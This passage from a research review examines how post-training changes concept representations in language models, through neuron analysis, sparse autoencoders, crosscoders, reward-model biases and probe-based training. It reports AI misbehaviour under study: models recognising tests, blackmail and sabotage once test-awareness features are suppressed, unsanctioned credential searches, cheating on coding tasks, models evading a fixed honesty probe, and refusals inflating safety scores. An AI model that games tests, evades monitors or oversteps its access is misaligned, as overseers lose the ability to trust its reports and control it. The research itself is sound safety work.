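| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. In every model, slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so the net reduction was modest. The last column looks more impressive than it is because it includes only neurons chosen for moving away from toxicity and leaves out those that offset them.

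In a second intervention, which used no information from the DPO model, Yang and colleagues changed the activity of 55% of neurons by 1%, in whichever direction would reduce toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. Its ability to predict ordinary text declined less than under DPO, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely. Very small changes throughout a model can therefore have a large effect on its behaviour.

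Yang and colleagues thus confirmed that DPO leaves the weights almost unchanged, but they did not confirm that it works mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons. Both teams suggest that the weights stay close to the original because DPO penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on artificial tasks, in which fine-tuning without such a penalty added "wrappers" in late layers. The penalty is a plausible explanation, but neither team tested it, and their experiments covered only one concept and one training method.

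### Can one dictionary describe both models?

Neurons are awkward units for this kind of comparison because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has coordinates, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h(x)\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

The vector d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j(x) is how active the feature is on text x, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all f_j(x) at zero. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

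*Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning mostly gives existing features new weights, and adds some chat-specific features that matter less for predicting the next token. The evidence comes from replacing the chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. If post-training replaced the base model's concepts, a dictionary learned from the base model should describe the chat model badly. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, dictionaries from the base model worsened predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model.

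*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar result in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base model's dictionaries worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned model as that model's own dictionaries, except at the deepest layer tested.

These tests average over a lot of text, so a dictionary could score well while describing a rare but important concept badly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a possible example in Gemma. Base and chat dictionaries caused similar prediction losses, but the chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.98, versus 0.86 for the base dictionary. Measured by squared length, the base dictionary's reconstruction misses about 26% of the refusal direction, and the chat dictionary's misses about 4%.

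That difference could come from the dictionaries' training data rather than a change in the model. The researchers made the chat dictionary by training the base one further on chat conversations, so it had seen more text of the relevant kind. Training dictionaries for both models on the same conversations would make the comparison fairer.

### Features that seem new in the chat model

Comparing models directly makes it easier to find what post-training added. Anthropic likens this approach, called model diffing, to the tools that show programmers the 50 lines that changed in a program of a million. One such method is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It uses the same feature activities f_j(x) for both but gives each feature a separate vector in each model:

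$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Crosscoders can also compare models from different families, because each model has its own vectors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

A feature that matters only in the chat model should have a long chat vector and a base vector close to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a score from earlier work:

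$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector is zero. A feature counts as "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9. But as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, standard crosscoders aren't trained to separate shared features from exclusive ones, so researchers have to infer exclusivity from the vectors afterwards.

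The original crosscoder charges a penalty for the length of each vector, which can make old features look new. Suppose a feature has a strength c of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For an activity of 1, training chooses a length s that minimises

$$(c-s)^2+\lambda s$$

so s is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.6, the chat vector has length 0.7 and the base vector has length zero. The score is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85, below the cut-off for a chat-only feature.

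The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two without increasing the penalty. A shared feature with vectors of length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty, and so does a pair of chat-only and base-only features with one vector of length 1 each. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

The researchers tested each chat-only feature by measuring how well its chat vector explained the base model's activations. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to chat. A different design, BatchTopK, has no direct penalty on vector length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Splitting a concept in two would take up two of the limited feature slots, so this design discourages it. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

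The researchers then tested whether these features affect the chat model's answers. They added the features to the base model's activations at the middle layer, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's usual ones. Among the highest-scoring BatchTopK features, the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of the answer, while the bottom half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed only 78% of the gap there and 59% over whole answers, so they missed a good deal of what training had changed.

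The genuine chat-only features include ones for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, missing information, jokes and the requested length of an answer. Some are specific. One had a peak activity of 57 on a prompt about when the model was scared, but only 16 on a prompt about when people are scared. Another responded to a remark about disliking French people but not to a question about building a bomb, which suggests that refusal has more than one trigger inside the model.

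About 40% of these features activate mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Post-training may therefore partly change where in a conversation the model collects information.

A chat-only feature might represent a concept the base model already had. For example, a base model might have a direction for falsehood that is active when it reads about a hoax, and post-training might make that direction active when a user makes a false claim. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation in both models, so it might need a separate chat-only feature for the user's claim. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new features from old ones that become active in new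 situations. Comparing each chat-only feature's vector with the base model's directions for the same concept in ordinary text would help tell them apart.

### Features that changed during Claude's post-training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies a similar comparison to a frontier model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training. It also worked well on other snapshots, where its reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable. They then measured which features became more active between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. The early snapshot had already gone through some post-training, so the comparison could miss changes at the very start.

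The table gives some of the features that rose most on each set of prompts. Most of the labels come from an automatic system.

| Prompts | Features among the three that rose most |
|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Fake or suspicious content; AI refusal and cautious language |
| Blackmail scenarios | Machine-generated text; rationalism and AI safety |
| Research sabotage | Fake or suspicious content; structured document formatting |
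| Financial crimes | Sexual role-play; requests for harmful instructions |
| Sycophancy test | Explanatory technical language; helpful assistant responses |
| Ordinary chat questions | Beginning of the user's message; punctuation that marks the speaker |

Feature activity hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. It changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in features for the chat format. So the middle-layer features stayed usable while post-training changed when they became active, much as *Gemma Scope* suggested for a smaller model.

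The increased activity of features for fake content may mean the model became more aware of being tested. For the artificial scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being in a test can't explain the increase. On other tests, Anthropic also measured activity on the model's answers, so those results may partly reflect what the model wrote.

Some features became less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and another for prompts that describe misaligned AIs. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature whose activity fell most represented an AI reflecting on itself.

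Anthropic also suppressed features and other directions related to being tested. The final model never misbehaved on 100 artificial scenarios without suppression, but suppressing some of these directions made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour. The same kind of intervention had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot. Later training may have made good behaviour depend less on these directions, which would be a change in the connections. But the earlier snapshot already misbehaved occasionally without suppression, so its behaviour may simply have been easier to change.

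Which features change most depends on the model and the training. Anthropic compared several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, while features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests of misaligned behaviour. The researchers saw no pattern as worrying as the earlier rise in awareness of testing, although they inspected the results by hand and published only selected examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a related increase in the model's awareness of being graded during training.

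The most direct evidence about connections in a frontier model comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers found that the effect of steering with an individual feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity changed and how it affected behaviour. This made it hard to explain changes in misbehaviour by rises or falls in the activity of individual features. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

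A changed steering effect still doesn't prove that a connection changed, because some features have opposite effects at different strengths. In one test, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Moderately strengthening a feature for unsafe code reduced this searching by making the model refuse. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, because the model then tried to do the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misbehaviour more common, and only strengthening the feature further led to refusals.

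Suppose such a feature encourages an action when its activity is below 3 and triggers a refusal above that. If post-training raised the feature's usual activity from 0.5 to 2, adding 2 would encourage the action before post-training but trigger a refusal afterward, even if every connection stayed the same. Researchers therefore need to test adding a range of amounts in both snapshots and compare the effects at the same total activity.

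### In which layers do the changes lie?

Several results seem to place the largest changes in late layers. The base dictionaries for Dream-7B failed only at the deepest layer, the shifts in Claude's emotion readings grew with depth, and torsion changed most near the end of OLMo-2-7B. But a large change in late activations doesn't mean that training changed the late layers most. If training makes layer k add an extra amount δ_k to the residual stream, the total shift by layer l is

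$$\Delta h_l=\sum_{k\le l}\delta_k$$

If training makes each of 32 layers add an extra 0.1 in the same direction, the representation will have shifted by 0.8 after layer 8 and 3.2 after layer 32, even though training changed every layer equally. To find where the shift comes from, researchers need to measure what each layer adds, or swap layers one at a time between the models from before and after training.

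Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity grew through the layers, but they measured it along a probe direction taken from the final layer. They acknowledge that this choice of probe may explain part of that growth, because earlier layers could represent toxicity along somewhat different directions.

Late layers also contain information about what the model will write next. Suppose a base model would begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" and the assistant would begin with "Sorry". Their final activations must differ, because the last step turns them into probabilities for those words. A direction computed from these activations by comparing harmful and harmless requests would partly represent the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry", even if both models represented harm identically in their middle layers.

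Token position matters for the same reason, because activations just before the reply also reflect what the model is about to write. Reading the concept in the middle layers, at tokens within the request, reduces this problem. Researchers can also choose prompts that both models answer the same way.

Most of the evidence for stable features comes from layers where the upcoming answer should have less influence. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layer, as did Anthropic in its study of Sonnet 4.5. We know less about whether concepts survive in the final layers, where a changed concept is hardest to distinguish from a changed answer. Researchers could test this by applying a base model's final-layer dictionary to the chat model in the middle of an ordinary document and again just before a reply. If the dictionary failed only before the reply, the planned answer would be a more likely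 cause than changed concepts.

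## Does training reach the concepts that matter most?

A concept can matter because it strongly affects what a model does. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it resort to blackmail more often. A concept can also matter because its failure would do great harm, or because people give it a lot of weight when they decide whom to trust.

The concepts that affect the most replies aren't always the ones whose failures do the most harm. A model's representation of how long an answer should be affects nearly every reply, but a failure mostly wastes the reader's time. Corrigibility makes no difference to a request for a recipe, yet a model that resisted shutdown could do serious damage. A concept's importance doesn't depend on how easily a probe can read it, so the high probe scores for fairness and certainty in Yeo and colleagues' study don't show that those concepts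 are important.

The activation measurements below come from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The evidence from a frontier developer, OpenAI, covers only outputs.

### What people look for in others

Some researchers who split warmth into separate parts also tested which part matters most. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, found that people's ratings of their own groups fell into morality (honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness), sociability and competence, and that morality mattered most. When the researchers varied what participants learned about their group, only its morality affected how proud of it they felt or how much they distanced themselves from it.

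*Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* (Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin, 2014) extended this to individuals. Participants rated how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging someone's moral character and warmth, on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the average ratings for four groups of traits.

| Traits | For judging morality | For judging warmth |
|---|---|---|
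| Honest, fair, trustworthy, loyal and similar | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Kind, humble, empathetic and similar | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Sociable, funny, easygoing and similar | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Intelligent, organized, creative and similar | 3.94 | 3.84 |

Participants then judged people they knew. Goodwin (2015) reports in a review that traits such as honesty explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as traits such as sociability, after controlling for the overlap between the two. A ratio like this can be large just because the smaller share is close to zero. In a study of 235 *New York Times* obituaries, the ratio was a little over 2.5.

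Experiments gave the same ranking. The researchers described people in 12 roles, including a surgeon, a boss and a store cashier, and varied their moral and warm traits independently. Moral traits had a larger effect than warm traits in nine roles and an equal effect in the other three. The difference was larger for more important roles.

Other psychologists objected that people value morality only when it suits them. In their experiments, the preference for honest over dishonest people shrank or reversed when dishonesty would help participants reach a goal. Defenders replied that such cases are exceptions because most people think of themselves as moral. They added that morality counts in someone's favour whether or not the person is friendly or able, whereas friendliness and ability count for less in an immoral person. If that carries over to assistants, making a dishonest model more charming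 or capable would do little to make it trustworthy.

These findings about people may not carry over completely to AI assistants. The studies measured overall impressions of people, not decisions to rely on software. Competence added little to most impressions but helped predict impressions of US presidents, perhaps because people judge presidents by how well they do a job. People may judge assistants the same way. Honesty and fairness are still good candidates for the concepts that matter most to trust, but competence could matter more to trust in an assistant than to trust in a friend.

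### How training chooses its targets

None of the standard training methods specifies which concept to change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a concept only as much as doing so helps the model predict the example answers. A preference label records which of two answers someone chose, but not why.

Reward models usually learn from such labels through the Bradley–Terry formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\left(r(A)-r(B)\right)$$

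where r is the reward model's score. Fitting the formula increases the score of anything that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

Suppose the chosen answer is the more confident one in 80% of pairs and the more honest one in 60%, and that these two tendencies are independent. If each property counts as +1 when answer A has more of it and −1 when B does, the best weights are the log odds:

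$$w_{\text{confidence}}=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx1.39,\qquad w_{\text{honesty}}=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx0.41$$

The reward model gives a confident falsehood a 73% probability, σ(1.39 − 0.41), of being a better answer than a hesitant but honest one. A model trained on this reward would learn to weigh confidence above honesty, although nobody decided that it should.

Eldagla and colleagues looked for such weights in real data. They compared 11 concept directions in their Llama-based reward model with the direction it uses to score answers. They also fitted a new scoring direction to the choices of 941 people in a public preference dataset. The table gives some of the cosines.

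| Concept | Reward model's scoring direction | Direction fitted to people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.49 | 0.065 |
| Factuality | 0.46 | 0.035 |
| Safety | 0.42 | 0.030 |
| Formatting | 0.36 | 0.053 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.077 |
| Fluency | −0.04 | 0.062 |
| Sycophancy | −0.40 | −0.032 |

The existing reward model rewards factuality much more than confidence. People's choices show the reverse, with confidence ranking first among all 11 concepts. This is a reason to worry about preference labels, but the values in the second column are not robust. Those for safety and sycophancy could be due to chance, since two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. When the researchers split the people into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, although they scored answers similarly. The concept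 directions also depend on which language model wrote the examples.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and some of its preferences come from that model instead of from the labels it is trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open reward models built on either Gemma or Llama. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, had given their highest scores to variations of "Love" (the Gemma version) and "Freedom" (the Llama version).

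To measure this more broadly, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (achieving one's goals) and communion (relationships with others). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the top ten answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

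On the positive questions, Llama's reward models also ranked moral words about fairness and authority higher, while Gemma's ranked those about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The fairness ranking didn't clearly reverse on the negative questions, so that result is less certain than the one for agency and communion.

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the language models' own output probabilities, in both the pretrained and the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. To compare larger models, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the token's score is

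$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

The first factor prevents irrelevant tokens from dominating. For example, a token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only about 0.0000035. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruct models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

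Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Training on more preference data reduced the gap, and with roughly 100,000 pairs it largely disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to write text and may have preserved its preferences too.

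These training runs began from instruct models, so by themselves they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training. The matching pattern in the pretrained models' probabilities is the better evidence for pretraining's effect. The study also measured scores for single words, not the reward models' internal representations. Still, it shows that even with careful labels about honesty or fairness, a developer doesn't fully control which answers earn a high reward, because the choice of starting model also affects this.

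### Rewarding chosen traits

A developer can instead decide which traits to reward and write scoring criteria for them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits to address recurring worries in alignment research that models may be dishonest, resist correction, exploit loopholes, seek power or please one user at other people's expense. They based the choice more on potential harm than on what people look for in others, although truthfulness and fairness meet both criteria. The researchers don't claim that the list is complete, and they say the public should deliberate on the wider question of which values AI should have.

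A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of a trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a user preparing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real. The scoring criteria reward a plain retraction and penalise invented citations. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

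The researchers tested seven of the traits on new conversations and scored the results from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that training closed.

| Trait | Baseline | Trait training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (same standards if the parties swapped places) | 0.532 | 0.764 | 50% |
| Resistance to decisions by prestige or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 | 49% |
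| Protecting the less powerful party | 0.499 | 0.724 | 45% |
| Planning for what could go wrong | 0.372 | 0.576 | 32% |
| Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 | 28% |
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 27% |
| Transparency about assumptions and uncertainty | 0.323 | 0.467 | 21% |

Every trait improved, but training closed much less of the gap to a perfect score for truthfulness and transparency than for fairness. This doesn't prove that honesty is harder to train, because the tests may not be equally hard and a perfect score may be out of reach on some of them.

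The benefits also spread beyond these traits. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the researchers restricted the special training data to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and it raises the same problem of interpretation, because training may have strengthened one general tendency instead of changing the concepts of fairness, truthfulness and corrigibility separately.

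A control experiment shows that the improvements depended on the scoring criteria. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait criteria improved significantly on seven. Training on conversations about honesty is evidently not enough if the model is rewarded for something else.

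Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused, and still found an average gain of 0.110 across 20 evaluations. But seven of those evaluations cover traits that the training targeted, and the average gain on the other 13 is about 0.061. Three of the 13 show almost no gain once refusals are excluded: 0.002 on a test of scheming, 0.011 on deception about images and −0.003 on deception in the model's written reasoning. More frequent refusals could account for much of the improvement on those three tests, which measure something close to the honesty that people care about most.

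The trained model also seemed harder to corrupt. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. However, the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment didn't measure activations. The researchers checked whether another model could detect misbehaviour by reading the trained model's written reasoning, and detection was as good as before or better on three tests. But written reasoning is an output, so the results don't show whether training changed the model's concept of fairness or only its answers. Extracting directions for the 15 traits from both the trained model and the baseline would help settle this.

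### Training against a probe that keeps up

Developers can also aim at a concept from the inside, by using a probe as the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this for harmfulness and dishonesty. The researchers first trained probes to give a positive score z to activations from dishonest answers and a negative score to those from honest ones. The language model then wrote its own answers, and fine-tuning minimised

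$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\right)+\beta\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where T is the set of tokens in the answers, h_t is the activation at token t, and K is the number of probes at each layer. A token adds nothing to the first term once every probe scores it at −1 or below. At a score of 0.5 it adds 1.5, which pushes its activation towards the honest side. The second term is a KL penalty, calculated on ordinary instructions.

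After each model update, the researchers trained the probes a little further on the same labelled examples, using the model's new activations, so the probes could track the concept as its representation changed.

For honesty, researchers trained Qwen3-14B with examples in which instructions told a model to deceive, then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.75 with several linear probes, and to 0.70 with several non-linear probes. General ability stayed about the same, and the answers remained coherent. In one case, the original model wrote a forceful article arguing that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while the trained model objected that the claim was false.

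With only 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between 0.47 and 0.63 is about 0.07, so the gain from a single probe is fairly uncertain. The gain to 0.75 is much too large to be luck. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose among saved versions of the model partly by MASK score.

The results for harmfulness were more mixed. The researchers started with models that comply with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. Probe training made the models much less harmful, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The probes identified what to avoid, and nothing in the training described a good answer. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" was an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text.

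Critics argue that developers should never train models on interpretability signals, because a model could learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour, and developers would lose a way to detect misbehaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called such training "the most forbidden technique". Part of the experiment supports this worry, because when the researchers kept the harmfulness probes fixed, the probe loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful.

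The researchers reply that the danger comes from keeping the probe fixed, and that updating it lets training change behaviour without hiding the concept. They trained new linear probes on the finished models. These distinguished honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.99 in the original model), and harmful from harmless ones with 0.85 to 0.90 (0.88 to 0.89 in the original). The researchers present this as evidence against a complete ban, but leave open whether the result would hold under stronger training.

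Their reply is convincing for the fixed examples they tested the probes on. An AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.99 would mean about 12% less separation, assuming bell curves of equal spread, so little information was lost. But these examples resemble the ones the probes were trained on. The trained model still lied on at least a quarter of the MASK prompts, and a probe could separate labelled examples well yet miss many of those lies, which a safety monitor would need to catch. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might also learn to satisfy even a probe that keeps changing.

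### Why the amount of change can mislead

The fixed-probe experiment also shows that a large change doesn't prove good targeting, since the activations moved far enough to satisfy the probe without making the models harmless. Large changes can also be side effects, like the shrinking distances for refusal and power-seeking in Elcock and colleagues' study. They can even be for the worse, as could happen to a model's representation of honesty if the model were rewarded for satisfying customers.

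A small change in a concept's representation doesn't prove that training neglected it. Preference training adjusts a model most on the examples it gets wrong. In the Bradley–Terry formula, each labelled pair's training update is weighted by 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model already gives to the correct choice. A pair with a P of 99% has a weight of 0.01, one-fiftieth of the 0.5 for a pair with a P of 50%. The probe loss similarly excludes tokens that are already well on the honest side. If a base model represents a concept well and the assistant already uses it properly, successful training should leave it nearly unchanged. The truth direction may be an example.

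Training may barely change a concept's representation because the model already handled the concept well, or because the training data never called for a change. Activations alone don't distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to measure how far the model's behaviour fell short before training and how much of that shortfall remained afterwards. For example, if the honesty direction hardly moved, a score of 0.95 on honesty before training would mean there was little to fix, while a score of 0.47 both before and after would mean training had failed to correct a large shortfall.

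Training can also improve behaviour through the connections that use a concept, in which case the concept itself may hardly change.

### Comparing change with importance

Vetter and colleagues and Anthropic both compared how much each feature changed with how strongly it affects behaviour, and neither team found that the features that changed most had the strongest effects. Neither team considered the harm a failure would do or the weight people give a concept when deciding whom to trust. Elcock and colleagues and *MENTIS* measured change in several concepts at once but didn't rank them by importance.

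A direct test could follow Olmo 3 through its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. Before looking at any results, the researchers would fix a list of about 30 concepts, including honesty, fairness, corrigibility, friendliness and competence, along with controls such as the length of the prompt. They would then score each concept for importance in three separate ways:

- For causal effect, they would steer the base model and each later checkpoint by the same amount relative to a typical activation, and measure how much the answers change on a fixed set of tasks.
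- For harm, they would ask specialists to estimate how often a failure would occur and how bad it would be.
- For trust, they would adapt the experiments of Goodwin and colleagues. Participants would read about assistants whose honesty, friendliness and competence varied independently, then decide which one to rely on for a tax return or a medical question.

For each stage of training, the researchers would measure changes in each concept's direction, separability, activity and readout, and in its behavioural shortfall. They could then correlate each importance ranking with the amount of change among concepts that started with similar shortfalls. If developers target their training well, behaviour should improve most for important concepts with large shortfalls, regardless of how much their directions change.

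The number of concepts matters a good deal. With n independent concepts, a correlation has to exceed roughly

$$\tanh\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

to be distinguishable from chance. That is 0.75 for seven concepts, the number for which Elcock and colleagues extracted directions, and 0.36 for 30. But concepts overlap. Eldagla and colleagues calculated that their 11 directions contained only about as much variety as 3.5 independent ones, partly because "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. At that rate, a list of 30 concepts would be worth about ten, and only a correlation above 0.63 would count as evidence. Researchers would do better to choose concepts whose directions differ than to add more names for the same few.
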